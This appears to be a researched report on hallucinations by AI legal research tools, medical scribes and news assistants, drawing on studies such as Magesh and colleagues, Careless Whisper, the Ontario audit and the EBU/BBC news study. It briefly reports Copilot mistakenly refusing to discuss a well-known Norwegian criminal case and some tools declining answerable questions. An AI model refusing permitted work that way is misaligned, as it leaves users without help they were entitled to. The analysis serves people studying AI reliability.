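Westlaw's answers were also the longest, averaging 350 words against 219 for Lexis+ AI, which gave them more chances to contain an error. But length probably explains only part of the gap. If every word were equally likely to introduce an error, lengthening Lexis+ AI's answers to 350 words would raise its error rate from 21 to about 31 percent, still well below Westlaw's 44 percent.

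### How retrieval works and where it fails

The companies publish few technical details, but a typical retrieval system works like this:

1. Software converts the question into a list of numbers, called an embedding. Texts with similar meanings get similar numbers.
2. A search compares these numbers with those of the stored documents and fetches the closest matches, often using keywords as well.
3. The software adds passages from those documents to the question.
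4. A language model predicts an answer from the combined text.

If someone asks what year a court decided an obscure case, the search can fetch the case record and the model only has to copy the date. Without retrieval, the model would have to rely on its training data, where the date may have appeared once or not at all.

The search can fetch the wrong document, because similar wording does not make a case legally relevant. Magesh and colleagues asked Lexis+ AI for notable opinions by Judge Luther A. Wilgarten, who is fictional. It cited *Luther v. Locke*, a real but obscure case that a different judge decided. The researchers suspect the search matched the plaintiff's surname and the word "judge", which appears nine times in the short ruling. The model then attributed the opinion to Wilgarten instead of answering that it found no such judge.

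A model can also err even when it has the right document. California courts, following *Arturo D.*, once allowed police to search a car for identification if the driver could not produce any. *People v. Lopez* later overturned that rule, but Lexis+ AI presented it as current law and cited *Lopez* in support. Courts usually describe an old rule before they reject it, so a passage from the overruling decision can look like support for the rule.

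Sometimes the model states the opposite of what a court decided. In answer to a question about loan fraud, Westlaw's tool stated that a lender who receives the collateral has recovered part of the loan money, and cited the Supreme Court's decision in *Robers v. United States*. The Court had held that the lender has not.

Westlaw's tool also stated some rules from overruled cases without citing any source. Magesh and colleagues suspect that the software adds citations after the model has generated the answer, and leaves out cases that Westlaw has flagged as bad law. If so, the filter meant to prevent citations to bad law also keeps lawyers from seeing the source of the claims they most need to check.

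### Which errors are fabrications and which are errors of logic

The claim that Wilgarten wrote *Luther v. Locke* is fabricated. So is a paragraph that Westlaw's tool attributed to the federal bankruptcy rules, which contain no such text. The paragraph's content seems to have come from a 1996 court decision that the search had retrieved, so retrieval may have provided the material for the fabrication.

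Westlaw's tool made a logic error about *Bragg v. Linden Research*. The court wrote that Linden, the company behind the online game Second Life, had announced that it would recognise players' intellectual property. The tool concluded that the court itself had recognised those rights, but a court can report a party's announcement without endorsing it. The *Arturo D.* answer contains a similar mistake, since a rule is not valid just because *Lopez* describes it.

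The *Robers* error is harder to classify. The answer contradicts its source, so it is unfaithful, but nobody outside the company can tell whether the model misread the passage or drew a bad inference from it.

Magesh and colleagues estimated the causes of each hallucination by comparing the answers with the documents the tools listed. Poor retrieval contributed to 47 percent of Lexis+ AI's hallucinations but only 20 percent of Westlaw's. Reasoning errors contributed to 28 percent of Lexis+ AI's and 61 percent of Westlaw's. Better search would therefore have helped Lexis+ AI much more than Westlaw, whose model often had relevant text but misinterpreted it. These estimates are rough because the tools do not show which passages reached the model, and one hallucination can have several causes.

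The tools rarely agreed with a user's mistake, and such agreement contributed to 6 percent or less of each tool's hallucinations. Lexis+ AI and Westlaw often corrected false premises, while Ask Practical Law AI mostly declined to answer questions that contained them. ChatGPT had done much worse in *Mata*, when it supplied whatever cases Schwartz asked for.

### The dispute over the results

The first version of the study, from May 2024, compared Lexis+ AI with Ask Practical Law AI and did not include Westlaw's main tool. LexisNexis promoted the outcome as a win over its rival in *Stanford Study Finds Lexis+ AI Provides Accurate Responses* (2024).

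Thomson Reuters objected that the researchers had tested the wrong product. In the company's *AI on Trial*, an executive said it had designed Ask Practical Law AI to decline questions outside its guides. According to LawNext's *Stanford Will Augment Its Study Finding That AI Legal Research Tools Hallucinate* (2024), Daniel Ho, one of the study's authors, replied that the company had refused three requests for access to the Westlaw tool.

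The choice of product changed the answer to at least one question. Stanford HAI's *AI on Trial* (2024) reports that when researchers asked Ask Practical Law AI why Justice Ginsburg had dissented in *Obergefell*, the tool cited her views on international copyright. She had joined the majority, and the case had nothing to do with copyright. When a law firm's knowledge officer put the same question to Westlaw's tool, it correctly answered that she did not dissent.

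Thomson Reuters then gave the researchers access to the Westlaw tool, which answered about twice as many questions accurately as Ask Practical Law AI but also hallucinated about twice as often. The results did not support the company's claims about reliability, although it had been right that the first comparison was unfair.

Mike Dahn, who ran Westlaw product management at Thomson Reuters, responded that internal tests showed about 90 percent accuracy on the questions customers ask. He wrote that the study included types of question the company rarely or never sees. Both results could be right, since Magesh and colleagues chose difficult questions and do not present their rates as estimates for everyday use. But hallucination rates were also high on general legal research questions, and outsiders cannot check the 90 percent figure because the company has not released its tests.

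LexisNexis replied that it had released a better version in late April 2024, just after the tests, and that the study used a wider definition of hallucination than its own. It had promised only that its linked citations were free of hallucinations, meaning that they led to real documents. Magesh and colleagues answer that, by this standard, a tool that linked to *Brown v. Board of Education* in reply to every question would be free of hallucinations. The study's definition is more useful to lawyers, who need a case that supports their argument.

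### Tests of newer tools

LLRX's *"Hallucinations" by West & Lexis AI?* (2026) points out that the 2024 rates predate LexisNexis's Protégé, released in January 2025, and Westlaw's current CoCounsel, released that August.

Vals AI, a company that benchmarks AI models, tested three smaller legal research products and ChatGPT in July 2025. LLRX reports that the legal products scored 78 to 81 percent for accuracy, ChatGPT 80 and human lawyers 69. ChatGPT could search the web, so the test partly compared two kinds of retrieval. Accuracy fell by 14 points on questions that required comparing the law of many states. Westlaw advertises that its tool for this task can "save hours or even days", according to *Benchmarking Legal RAG* (2026).

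LLRX reports that in an experiment with 127 law students, those using Vincent AI, a legal tool with retrieval, made about as many hallucination errors as those working without AI. Students using OpenAI's o1-preview, a reasoning model without retrieval, produced better analysis but introduced hallucinations. Both groups worked much faster than those without AI.

*Open-Sourcing Harvey's Long Horizon Legal Agent Benchmark* (Grupen, Pereyra and Pereyra, 2026) describes a demanding test from Harvey, a legal AI company. In each task, a model receives an instruction and a client's files and has to produce a finished document. In an example from LawNext's *Some Thoughts on Harvey's Launch of LAB* (2026), the model reviews the contracts of a software company in a $458 million takeover and writes a memo for the buyer's lawyers and board. The memo has to meet all 57 criteria to pass.

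Gemini 4 Argon led Vals AI's *HLAB-Vals-1.1* (2026), which uses 120 of Harvey's private tasks, in November 2026. It met 96 percent of the criteria but passed only 27 percent of the tasks. Small failure rates add up across many criteria, as they do across the steps of a long argument. At 96.3 percent per criterion, a model with independent errors would meet all 57 criteria only about 12 percent of the time. Claude Fable 5.2 had the highest accuracy on AA-Omniscience but passed 5 percent of the tasks, so accurate factual recall does not guarantee complete legal work.

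A memo fails if it misstates a contract on a point the criteria cover or if it omits an issue. The score does not separate the two, so we can't read the other 73 percent as a hallucination rate. The models work offline from files they receive, so the benchmark tests how well they use documents but not whether they can find the right case.

Thomson Reuters (2026) now describes the problem in similar terms, writing in August that a response "can identify the right doctrine but apply it incorrectly".

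### *United States v. Farris*

In April 2026, the Sixth Circuit, a federal appeals court, dealt with a brief that a lawyer had drafted with CoCounsel in *United States v. Farris*. John Farris had pleaded guilty to drug charges and was appealing his sentence, which the trial judge had increased because of his leadership role. A staff member of his court-appointed lawyer, Steven Howe, uploaded documents from the case to CoCounsel, which generated a first draft. Howe worked on the draft for six hours and filed it.

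The judges became suspicious because the file was called "CoCounsel Skill Results". They then found three quotations that did not appear in the cited sources, although every source was real. The brief also claimed that the court had reversed a similar increase in *United States v. Washington*, but the court had upheld it. The court did overturn an increase in *United States v. Anthony*, but over a method of counting that was irrelevant to Farris's appeal.

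Howe admitted that the false quotations came from the AI and that he had not checked the draft properly. The court refused to pay him for the appeal, referred him for possible discipline and replaced him. Farris had to wait longer for a decision while a new lawyer wrote new briefs.

Under the ruling, citing real authorities "does not absolve" a lawyer who misrepresents them. The court also warns against relying on a tool because it comes from a trusted legal publisher, citing Magesh and colleagues. The case is evidence that a product newer than the ones they tested can produce the same kinds of error in real work. It does not show how often this happens, because nobody knows how many accurate briefs lawyers have written with CoCounsel.

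A public defender interviewed for *How Can AI Augment Access to Justice?* (2025) found that the Westlaw and Lexis tools often cite cases that "do not stand for the principles" attributed to them. According to *Commit or Abstain?* (2026), a federal court in October 2026 reviewed filings whose author admitted taking claims from a Westlaw AI tool without checking them.

### What retrieval fixes and why misgrounded citations are slow to detect

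Retrieval can supply facts that a model never learned, including recent ones. LLRX reports that in one law school exam, OpenAI's o3 applied the *Chevron* doctrine, a rule about deference to government agencies that the Supreme Court had overruled in June 2024. The model's training data ended in May, before the decision. A search could have found the decision, but the model would still have had to identify that it replaced the old rule.

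How long it takes to catch an error depends on what is false. UNC Law Library reports that Lexis plans to label four kinds of hallucination in court decisions: an invented citation, an invented case name attached to a real citation, an invented quotation, and an invented holding. Looking up the citation exposes the first two, and searching the text of the case exposes a false quotation. An invented holding takes longer to catch because the reader has to find the relevant passage and work out whether it gives the court's decision, a party's argument, or a rule the court rejected.

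A citation may describe a holding accurately and still not support the argument it is used for. *Legal LLM Hallucination Should Be Evaluated as Failure of Legal Warrant* (2026) argues that a citation also has to fit the jurisdiction, the date and the stage of the case, among other things. The text of a decision may not show that a later court overruled it, so the reader has to check other cases too.

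Suppose a brief has 20 citations, and confirming that a case exists takes one minute but checking what it decided takes 15 (invented figures). Looking for fake cases would take 20 minutes, while looking for misgrounded citations would take five hours, which could use up much of the time the tool had saved. Stanford HAI notes that the law firm Paul Weiss tested an AI product for nearly a year and a half without producing "hard metrics", because checking its output made any efficiency gains hard to measure.

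A misgrounded citation also gives the reader less reason to check. When Schwartz searched for *Varghese*, he found nothing, which should have warned him. A search for *Washington* brings up a real decision about the sentencing rule at issue in Farris's appeal, and a lawyer has to read it to learn that the defendant lost on that point.

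## False entries in patient records and a disease that does not exist

Many doctors now use AI scribes, which record a consultation and draft the patient note. A speech recognition model transcribes the recording, and a language model summarises the transcript. Either model can add something that nobody said, and the language model cannot check the transcript against the recording because it receives only the text. An error in the note can be harder to check than a false legal citation, which a lawyer can look up, because the doctor may have only a memory of the conversation to compare it with.

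### Speech recognition and silence

OpenAI released the speech recognition model Whisper in September 2022, and it soon became part of medical software. The Associated Press reported in October 2024 that more than 30,000 clinicians used a transcription tool that Nabla had built on Whisper, and that Nabla deleted the original recordings.

Koenecke, Choi and colleagues (2024), in *Careless Whisper*, ran 13,140 short speech clips through the model in April 2023 and again in May. The clips came from interviews with 437 people, some of whom had aphasia, a language disorder that often follows a stroke. The researchers compared the two transcripts of each clip because invented text tended to change between runs while real words stayed the same. One speaker said only "pick the bread and peanut butter". The April transcript added softened butter in a mixing bowl, and the May transcript added sticks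 to dip in egg wash.

A manual review confirmed invented text in 187 clips, or 1.4 percent. This is probably an undercount, since the method misses any invented text that was the same both times. Of the 312 faulty transcripts, 38 percent contained something the researchers considered harmful, such as violence, a made-up relative or illness, or a link to a website. When one speaker described calling the fire department to rescue a father and a cat, Whisper added a "blood-soaked stroller".

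Pauses seem to be part of the cause. Like a chatbot, Whisper predicts text token by token, but it uses the audio as well as the preceding text. When speech is clear, the audio largely determines the next token. During a pause, the audio contains little except background noise, so patterns from the training text have more influence and the model may add text that continues the story. Whisper ended its transcript of one retelling of *Cinderella* with "Thank you for watching!", which suggests that some of those patterns come from online videos.

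The measurements fit this explanation, although the effect of pauses looks modest. On average, 41 percent of a clip from a speaker with aphasia contained no speech, compared with 15 percent for other speakers. Whisper invented text in 1.7 percent of the clips from speakers with aphasia and 1.2 percent of the others. But among speakers with aphasia, clips with invented text were 42.4 percent without speech, only slightly more than the 40.6 percent for the rest. Using a statistical model that accounted for the speaker's background, the researchers estimated that ten more percentage points without speech raise the odds of invented text by about 10 percent, and that each additional word raises them by about 6 percent.

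Koenecke and colleagues found no comparable inventions when they ran the 187 clips through services from Google, Amazon, Microsoft and two smaller companies, and concluded that the problem was specific to OpenAI. The comparison favoured the competitors, because the team had picked those clips because Whisper failed on them. In December 2023, only 12 of the 187 clips still produced invented text when run through Whisper. That spring, the same clips had produced it in 312 of 374 runs, so chance can't explain the improvement.

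Later researchers tested recordings that contain no speech, so any text the model produced was invented. *Investigation of Whisper ASR Hallucinations Induced by Non-Speech Audio* (2025) examined how the type and length of a sound affect the result, and compiled a list of Whisper's most common inventions so that software could delete them. Rates are still high in newer work. *Reducing Hallucinated Transcripts in Whisper via Hallucination Space Projection* (2026) cites 40.3 percent for Whisper large-v3. Models from companies other than OpenAI also invent text. In *Whisper-Aware LLM* (2026), four speech models originally from Alibaba and ByteDance generated text for 25 to 36 percent of noise recordings.

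Developers can reduce Whisper's hallucinations. In *Whisper Hallucination Detection and Mitigation via Hidden Representation Steering and Sparse AutoEncoders*, Aparin, Popov and colleagues (2026) adjusted the model's internal activity while it processed audio. This cut the hallucination rate on their own non-speech recordings from 87 to 27 percent, with a small loss of accuracy on real speech. Such recordings are a worst case because a consultation is mostly talk, though it does have silent stretches, such as when the doctor listens to the patient's chest.

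### Errors in clinical summaries

A language model can introduce errors into a patient's notes even when it works from an accurate transcript. Asgari, Montaña-Brown and colleagues (2025), in *A framework to assess clinical safety and hallucination rates of LLMs*, had GPT-4 summarise transcripts of mock primary care consultations. They tested 18 set-ups, most of them different prompts, on 25 consultations each. Two doctors compared every note with its transcript, and a senior clinician settled disagreements. A sentence counted as a hallucination if the transcript did not support it. An error counted as major if it could change the patient's diagnosis or treatment if left uncorrected.

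| | Hallucinations | Omissions |
|---|---|---|
| Share of sentences | 191 of 12,999 in the notes (1.47%) | 1,712 of 49,590 in the transcripts (3.45%) |
| Major errors | 84 (44%) | 286 (17%) |
| Average per note | 0.42 | 3.8 |
| Major errors per note | 0.19 | 0.64 |

The averages per note in the last two rows are calculated from the totals. Asgari and colleagues emphasise that a hallucination was more likely than an omission to be major. But omissions were so much more common that they accounted for over three quarters of the major errors, all of which a test that counted only hallucinations would have missed.

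A rate of 1.47 percent per sentence sounds low, but a note has many sentences. If each sentence has the same chance of being wrong, independently of the others, the chance of at least one hallucination in a 40-sentence note is

1 − (1 − 0.0147)^40 ≈ 0.45

For major hallucinations the rate is 84 in 12,999 sentences, or 0.65 percent, which would put at least one in about 23 percent of notes if errors were independent. Errors probably cluster, because one misreading of a conversation may produce several wrong sentences. The same number of errors would then fall in fewer notes. If they always came in pairs, for example, only about a quarter of notes would contain a hallucination of any kind.

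The average also mixes good and bad set-ups. One set-up, in which GPT-4 extracted a list of facts from the transcript and then wrote the note from that list, produced 54 of the 191 hallucinations. One of the best set-ups produced three hallucinations in 25 notes, two of them major, and no major omissions. However, the team refined its prompts and measured the results on the same small set of consultations, so the best prompts might do worse on new patients. All the researchers worked for Tortus AI, which makes an AI scribe.

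Fabrications made up 43 percent of the hallucinations and appeared mostly in the plan, the part of the note that lists next steps for patients and colleagues. Another 30 percent were negations, such as recording that a patient has no chest pain when the patient reported it. In 10 percent, the model supplied a cause that nobody had mentioned. For example, it is a logic error to attribute a patient's headaches to her new job when she mentioned both but did not link them.

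*MEDAI-LLM-SUMM*, a proposed checklist for research on medical summaries, cites a review of 30 studies in which reported hallucination rates ranged from 1.47 to 61.6 percent. Only one of the studies analysed the risk to patients.

### Tests of AI scribes in 2026

The province of Ontario has tested commercial scribes as part of buying them. Its procurement agency, Supply Ontario, gave vendors two simulated recordings of consultations, and medical professionals assessed the notes. The Auditor General of Ontario's *Use of Artificial Intelligence in the Ontario Government* (2026) examined the results for the 20 systems that won approval, and every one had made errors:

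- Nine systems invented content, such as a referral for therapy, an order for blood tests or a statement that there were "no masses found".
- Twelve recorded a different drug from the one the doctor prescribed.
- Seventeen missed key details of a patient's mental health problems in at least one of the two notes.

With two notes per system, nine out of 20 systems is roughly what we would expect if each note had a one in four chance of containing made-up information. The estimate is crude because it treats all the systems as equally reliable.

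These systems passed because accuracy was worth only 20 of 530 points, while a presence in Ontario was worth 159. A vendor needed 371 points and could have passed with zero for accuracy. The approved systems averaged 12 out of 20 for accuracy. Their real performance may have been worse, since vendors produced the notes on their own premises. The vendors signed a declaration that nobody had edited the notes, but they could have run each recording several times and submitted the best result.

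The minister responsible, Stephen Crawford, replied that the errors occurred in testing, not during appointments, according to Canadian HR Reporter's *AI systems for Ontario doctors hallucinate*. The audit's evidence supports this, but doctors could buy these systems after the tests. A better reply is that the software has changed. The C.D. Howe Institute (2026), a Canadian research organisation, notes that the findings apply to tools in use through summer 2025 and that such tools need regular retesting.

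The University of Washington's *AI scribe tools produce lower quality medical notes compared to human clinicians* (2026) describes a study by researchers at the US Veterans Health Administration, in which 11 AI scribes and 18 clinicians wrote notes from recordings of the same five primary care visits. Thirty raters, who did not know which notes came from software, scored them on ten aspects of quality. The human notes scored higher in every case. The AI scribes did especially badly on thoroughness, organisation and usefulness, and they also scored lower on accuracy.

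The study covers more products than the work by Asgari and colleagues, and its raters were blinded, so it is better evidence about the scribes that doctors buy. But it doesn't give an error rate, and a badly organised note can still be accurate. Clinicians in a study may also write more carefully than they would at the end of a long day.

### Bixonimania

Unlike an AI scribe, which is supposed to rely on one conversation, a medical chatbot can draw on the whole web, including false pages. In early 2024 Almira Osmanovic Thunström, a medical researcher at the University of Gothenburg, and her team invented an eye condition called bixonimania, in which blue light from screens supposedly makes the eyelids sore and discoloured. They described it in two blog posts and two papers on a preprint server, a site for research that has not been peer-reviewed.

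Osmanovic Thunström wanted to show her students how information gets from the web into a language model. In an interview for Scientific American's *This researcher made up a disease to test AI. It failed miserably*, she described the clues she planted for human readers. The lead author's name, Lazljiv Izgubljenovic, translates roughly as "the Lying Loser", and his university and its city do not exist. The disease's name ends in "-mania", a suffix used in psychiatry, not eye medicine. The acknowledgements thanked colleagues on the Starship Enterprise, and the funders included the Sideshow Bob Foundation, named after a villain in *The Simpsons*. The text also stated that "this entire paper is made up".

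Chatbots repeated the claim within weeks. Smithsonian magazine's *Scientists Invented a Disease to Test Whether A.I. Knew It Was Fake* reports that in April 2024 Microsoft's Copilot called bixonimania "an intriguing and relatively rare condition", and Google's Gemini said that too much blue light caused it. ChatGPT told users whether their symptoms matched. NDTV's *Researchers Invented A Fake Eye Condition* reports that Perplexity, an AI search engine, also repeated the claim.

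Some of these answers are weaker evidence because the questions named the disease, and a model might make up a description of any unfamiliar disease it is asked about. The researchers do not seem to have tried a second fake name that they had not published. Other answers came from questions about discoloured eyelids and blue light. In those, the chatbot introduced the name itself, which it could hardly have got from anywhere except the fake posts and papers. However, Osmanovic Thunström found that chatbots first suggested conjunctivitis and allergies, and proposed bixonimania after she had ruled out other causes and mentioned her screen time.

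Osmanovic Thunström expected the false claim to spread through Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages that developers use for pretraining. The claim spread so quickly that it suggests retrieval played a large part at first, because a new model usually takes months to train and release. Either way, the joke clues did not stop the claim from spreading, because a sentence announcing that the paper is made up is only one among many, and the rest resemble ordinary medical research.

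Repeating a false source is a different error from inventing a fact, although the user gets a false answer in both cases. Gemini repeated a false claim from the fake papers when it gave blue light as the cause, and Google's AI Overview likewise repeated a false source about microscopic bees. When ChatGPT supplied *Varghese*, no such source existed. The difference can be hard to see in the answer itself. Gadget Review's *AI Chatbots Confidently Diagnosed a Disease That Doesn’t Exist* mentions a prevalence of one in 90,000, which the chatbot either repeated from the fake papers or made up.

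The remedies also differ. Giving a model more documents helps with gaps in its knowledge but can make matters worse when one of the documents is a hoax. Repeating the question may expose a guess, but not a fake paper that the model relies on every time. Models can also invent details when the question contains a fake term. A review of AI in dementia care, *Generative large language models in the clinical management of Alzheimer’s disease*, cites research in which models gave detailed responses to fabricated clinical inputs in up to 82 percent of cases.

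A paper in *Cureus*, a peer-reviewed medical journal, then cited one of the preprints and described bixonimania as an emerging condition. Chatbots could now find the disease in a reviewed article, which Osmanovic Thunström believes strengthened their answers. The journal retracted the paper in March 2026, two years after the first blog post.

After *Nature* reported on the experiment in April 2026, several chatbots began to identify the disease as fake. By then many articles online called bixonimania a hoax, so the chatbots could have given the right answer by repeating what they found, without having become better at judging sources.

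### Evidence of harm to patients

The bixonimania experiment is unlikely to have seriously harmed many people. *‘Bixonimania’ Is a Fake Disease*, an article for nurses, reports that chatbots recommended seeing an eye doctor. That is sensible advice for someone with sore eyes. The team also consulted doctors and patients beforehand to keep the risk low.

The best-known case of serious harm is a poisoning that three doctors in Seattle reported in *Annals of Internal Medicine: Clinical Cases* in August 2025. A 60-year-old man who wanted to remove chloride from his diet consulted ChatGPT, then replaced table salt (sodium chloride) with sodium bromide he bought online. Three months later he went to a hospital, convinced that his neighbour was poisoning him. He had bromism, or bromide poisoning, which was common when sedatives contained bromide, and spent three weeks in hospital.

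The doctors never saw his conversation with ChatGPT, so nobody knows exactly what he asked or what it answered. When they asked an older version what could replace chloride, its suggestions included bromide. The answer included a note that context matters, but no specific health warning. Bromide can replace chloride for some purposes, such as cleaning, so the man may have received a true statement about chemistry and applied it to food. In that case, ChatGPT's failure to ask about his purpose would be dangerous, but its answer would not clearly be a hallucination.

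Incident databases add little evidence. The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, collects reports of AI failures, and its entries on both cases draw on existing reports. *AI Chatbots Spread False Medical Information After Experiment With Fabricated Disease* (2026) describes misled users only in general terms. *Ontario Medical AI Scribes Found to Produce Dangerous Errors and Hallucinations* (2026) warns of possible harm but names no injured patient. Its text, which is labelled "AI generated", also refers to errors in "some actual use", but the auditor's findings on accuracy come from simulated recordings.

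The lack of confirmed injuries is weak evidence of safety, because it is very hard to connect false notes to their effects. Suppose a scribe adds "no masses found" after a visit in which nobody examined the patient, and another doctor discovers a tumour eight months later. An investigator would have to show that no examination took place, that the software and not the doctor added the line, and that a correct note would have led to an earlier diagnosis. If the scribe's maker has deleted the recording, the investigator has to rely on what the doctor and patient remember about an ordinary appointment. Most such errors would probably be recorded as missed diagnoses, if anyone noticed them.

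### Whether doctors catch the errors

Officials and vendors usually respond that a doctor reviews every note. In Ontario, Crawford stressed that doctors make the final decisions on matters such as prescriptions, according to CP24 (2026). Automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's suggestion without checking it properly, weakens this safeguard. Reading a fluent draft takes less effort than recalling the whole conversation, and after fifty accurate notes a doctor has less reason to expect an error in the next.

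In a German study published in *Radiology* in 2023, 27 radiologists assessed mammograms with suggestions that they believed came from an AI system. Radiologists at every level of experience gave the correct rating about 80 percent of the time when the suggestion was right. When it was wrong, the least experienced were correct in about 20 percent of cases and the most experienced in about 45 percent.

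A 2025 simulation in *npj Digital Medicine* more closely resembles checking notes. Twenty primary care doctors answered patients' messages using AI drafts, some containing planted errors. The doctors sent between 35 and 45 percent of the faulty drafts unedited.

At the average rate that Asgari and colleagues found, a hundred 40-sentence notes would contain about 26 major hallucinations. If doctors also missed 40 percent of the errors in clinical notes, about 10 would remain after review. This calculation combines different tasks and an older model, so it only illustrates why review doesn't eliminate the risk. Doctors may catch more errors in notes because they took part in the conversation, but omissions may be harder to spot, since nothing on the page shows that something is missing.

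The Auditor General of Ontario found that doctors did not have to confirm in the software that they had checked a note, and recommended that vendors add such a step. This would record who approved the note but, as the signature on the *Mata* brief showed, would not guarantee that they had read it carefully. England relies more on regulating the product. Since April 2025, NHS England has told hospitals and doctors to use only scribes whose makers have registered them as medical devices, though in the lowest risk class.

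Software could also make checking easier. Asgari and colleagues gave their reviewers a program that highlighted the transcript passages closest to each sentence of the note. A doctor using it could quickly see that nothing in the transcript matched "no masses found". The program also matched transcript passages to the note, which is how reviewers found omissions. It can't reveal errors already in the transcript, so someone would still need the recording to catch a Whisper hallucination.

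### Time saved and errors in human notes

Doctors accept these risks because writing notes takes up much of their day and contributes to burnout. In a randomised trial with 238 doctors at UCLA, published in *NEJM AI* in 2025, Nabla's scribe cut the time spent on notes by about 10 percent compared with usual practice, while Microsoft's made no significant difference. The doctors used the scribes in only about a third of their visits, so the saving per recorded visit may have been greater.

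For a doctor who spends five minutes on each of 20 notes a day (invented figures), a 10 percent saving is ten minutes a day, or half a minute per note. One extra minute of checking per note would more than cancel it. The doctor might still prefer the scribe because it lets them look at the patient instead of the keyboard, and the trial found signs of reduced burnout.

Notes written by people also contain errors. Asgari and colleagues cite an earlier study that found an average of one error and four omissions per human-written note. In their own study, clinicians working from the same kind of transcripts as GPT-4 produced slightly more hallucinations than the model but fewer omissions. In an older comparison, *Developing and Evaluating Large Language Model–Generated Emergency Medicine Handoff Notes*, doctors' notes scored 4.90 out of 5 for correctness and the model's scored 4.52.

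The evidence therefore doesn't support the claim that scribes are already more accurate than doctors. The comparison most favourable to scribes comes from a company that sells one, and in the Veterans Health Administration's test of 11 products, people's notes scored higher. But that test scored the scribes' uncorrected drafts, and a doctor is supposed to correct a draft before it enters a patient's record. To find out whether scribes make records better or worse, researchers would have to compare signed notes from ordinary clinics, written with and without a scribe, against recordings of the visits.

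## AI assistants answering questions about the news

A person who asks a chatbot about an earthquake abroad can usually check the answer only by reading other reports, whereas a doctor who reads an AI-written note was present for the conversation it describes. *Unreliable AI answers are 'good enough' for most users of platforms* (Reeves, 2026) suggests that few people check, since only one in four ChatGPT users say they click through to links. The audience is also growing, and one in five people in Britain now uses AI to get news, according to a survey by the regulator Ofcom reported in *One in five Britons now using AI to access news* (Ponsford, 2026).

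One of the largest tests of AI assistants' answers about the news is *News Integrity in AI Assistants*, published in October 2025 by the BBC and the European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an alliance of public broadcasters. Twenty-two broadcasters from 18 countries took part, working in 14 languages, and found a significant problem in 45 percent of the answers.

### How the broadcasters graded the answers

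The organisers chose 30 questions from real audience searches, such as "Who is the Pope?" and "How many people died in the Myanmar earthquake?" Between 24 May and 10 June 2025, each broadcaster put them to the free versions of ChatGPT, Microsoft's Copilot, Google's Gemini and Perplexity, all of which could search the web. Every question began with a request to use the broadcaster's own reporting, for example "Use NPR sources where possible."

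The main results cover 2,709 answers that journalists could grade. They exclude answers to extra questions that some broadcasters added on local stories, which brought the total to just over 3,000. The 271 journalists did not know which assistant had produced each answer. They graded its accuracy, its sourcing, whether it separated opinion from fact, whether it wrongly attributed opinions to the broadcaster, and whether it gave enough context. An accuracy problem counted as significant if it could materially mislead the reader.

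The table gives the share of answers with a significant problem. The last three columns are calculated from the study's raw counts, and the quotation column covers only the 1,053 answers that contained a direct quotation.

| Assistant | Any significant problem | Sourcing | Facts | Quotations | Context |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 36% | 24% | 20% | 11% | 10% |
| Copilot | 37% | 15% | 18% | 4% | 23% |
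| Gemini | 76% | 72% | 14% | 20% | 13% |
| Perplexity | 30% | 15% | 16% | 11% | 10% |
| All four | 45% | 31% | 17% | 12% | 14% |

The EBU and BBC combine facts and quotations into one figure for accuracy problems, which is 20 percent overall and 18 to 22 percent for each assistant. Separating them shows that Gemini, by far the worst assistant overall, made the fewest significant factual errors, perhaps partly because its answers tended to be short. Its poor total comes almost entirely from sourcing. Of its answers, 42 percent had no link to a specific page, and 54 percent credited a source in a way that was wrong or impossible to check. When the Canadian broadcaster CBC asked about the Los Angeles fires, Gemini attributed its explanation to CBC News, but none of its five links led to CBC.

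The request at the start of each question may have caused some of this. Gemini seems to have responded to "Use CBC News sources" by naming CBC instead of searching its website. People rarely phrase questions that way, so Gemini might have done better with ordinary prompts. Excluding Gemini's answers, the share with a significant problem falls from 45 to about 34 percent.

Results also varied by type of question. Of the answers about deaths in the Myanmar earthquake, 47 percent had a significant problem other than sourcing, compared with 9 percent of those about how many countries would host the 2026 World Cup. The death toll kept changing for weeks, so many figures online had been correct when published but were out of date.

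The assistants refused to answer only 17 of 3,113 questions, or 0.5 percent, and some of those refusals were mistakes. For example, Copilot would not discuss a well-known Norwegian criminal case, perhaps because it involved sexual abuse. One BBC journalist complained that Gemini could not give "a simple and accurate 'we don't know'".

### Naming Pope Francis after his death

Pope Francis died on 21 April 2025, and the cardinals elected Leo XIV on 8 May. On 28 May the Finnish broadcaster Yle asked ChatGPT, in Swedish, who the pope was, and it named Francis. Gemini and Copilot gave the same answer in Dutch over the next two days. Copilot's answer also included the date of Francis's death.

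Naming Francis as pope after Leo's election fits data-driven bias better than fabrication, since the answer had been right for twelve years. The training data of a model trained mostly on text from before May 2025 would contain a huge number of examples of Francis being named as pope and few or no examples of Leo. One wrong answer can't establish a bias, but the study contains several similar ones. ChatGPT named Olaf Scholz as Germany's chancellor and Jens Stoltenberg as head of NATO after both had left office. Gemini named a former Belgian justice minister as the current one. Copilot gave the 2024 results when asked who had won Portugal's elections, although the country had voted again a month earlier. All these answers were out of date, as we would expect from training data that stops at a certain date.

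Copilot also made a logic error, because its answer named Francis as the current pope and said that he had died. It cited the Dutch Wikipedia page about Francis, which probably supplied the date of his death. If so, the search had found the fact that should have changed the answer. The model probably generated "The current pope is Francis" first, when the old association was strongest, and then added the date without revising the first sentence.

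ChatGPT's answer also gave a misgrounded citation for a true claim. It linked to a Wikipedia page about Yle for the details of Francis's election, which the page does not mention.

The study also contains a clearer example of a logic error. The Georgian broadcaster GPB asked Perplexity whether Elon Musk had made a Nazi salute. Perplexity found nothing about it on GPB's website, 1tv.ge, and concluded that, according to 1tv.ge, Musk had not made one. GPB's journalists called this "a logical error", because a website can leave out an event without denying that it happened.

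The best example of fabrication is Perplexity's answer about a strike by refuse collectors in Birmingham, England. Under the heading "Key Quotes", it gave a statement by the city council that the BBC could not find anywhere. It also changed a real quotation from the union leader Sharon Graham, replacing "savage pay cuts" with "drastic pay reductions". The second error is harder to notice because the meaning is roughly right.

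Developers want models to reject false premises, but Gemini made the unusual mistake of rejecting a true one when two broadcasters asked why NASA astronauts had been stuck in space. Two astronauts had spent nine months on the International Space Station instead of eight days because their spacecraft had malfunctioned. Gemini called the idea that astronauts had been stuck a misconception and suggested to Yle that the user might be thinking of a science fiction film.

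### What the 45 percent includes

The 45 percent covers more than false answers. An accurate answer without links has a significant sourcing problem, and one that leaves out important background has a problem with context. The 20 percent for accuracy is the closest figure to a hallucination rate, but it is approximate because it includes outdated facts and excludes true statements that the cited source does not support.

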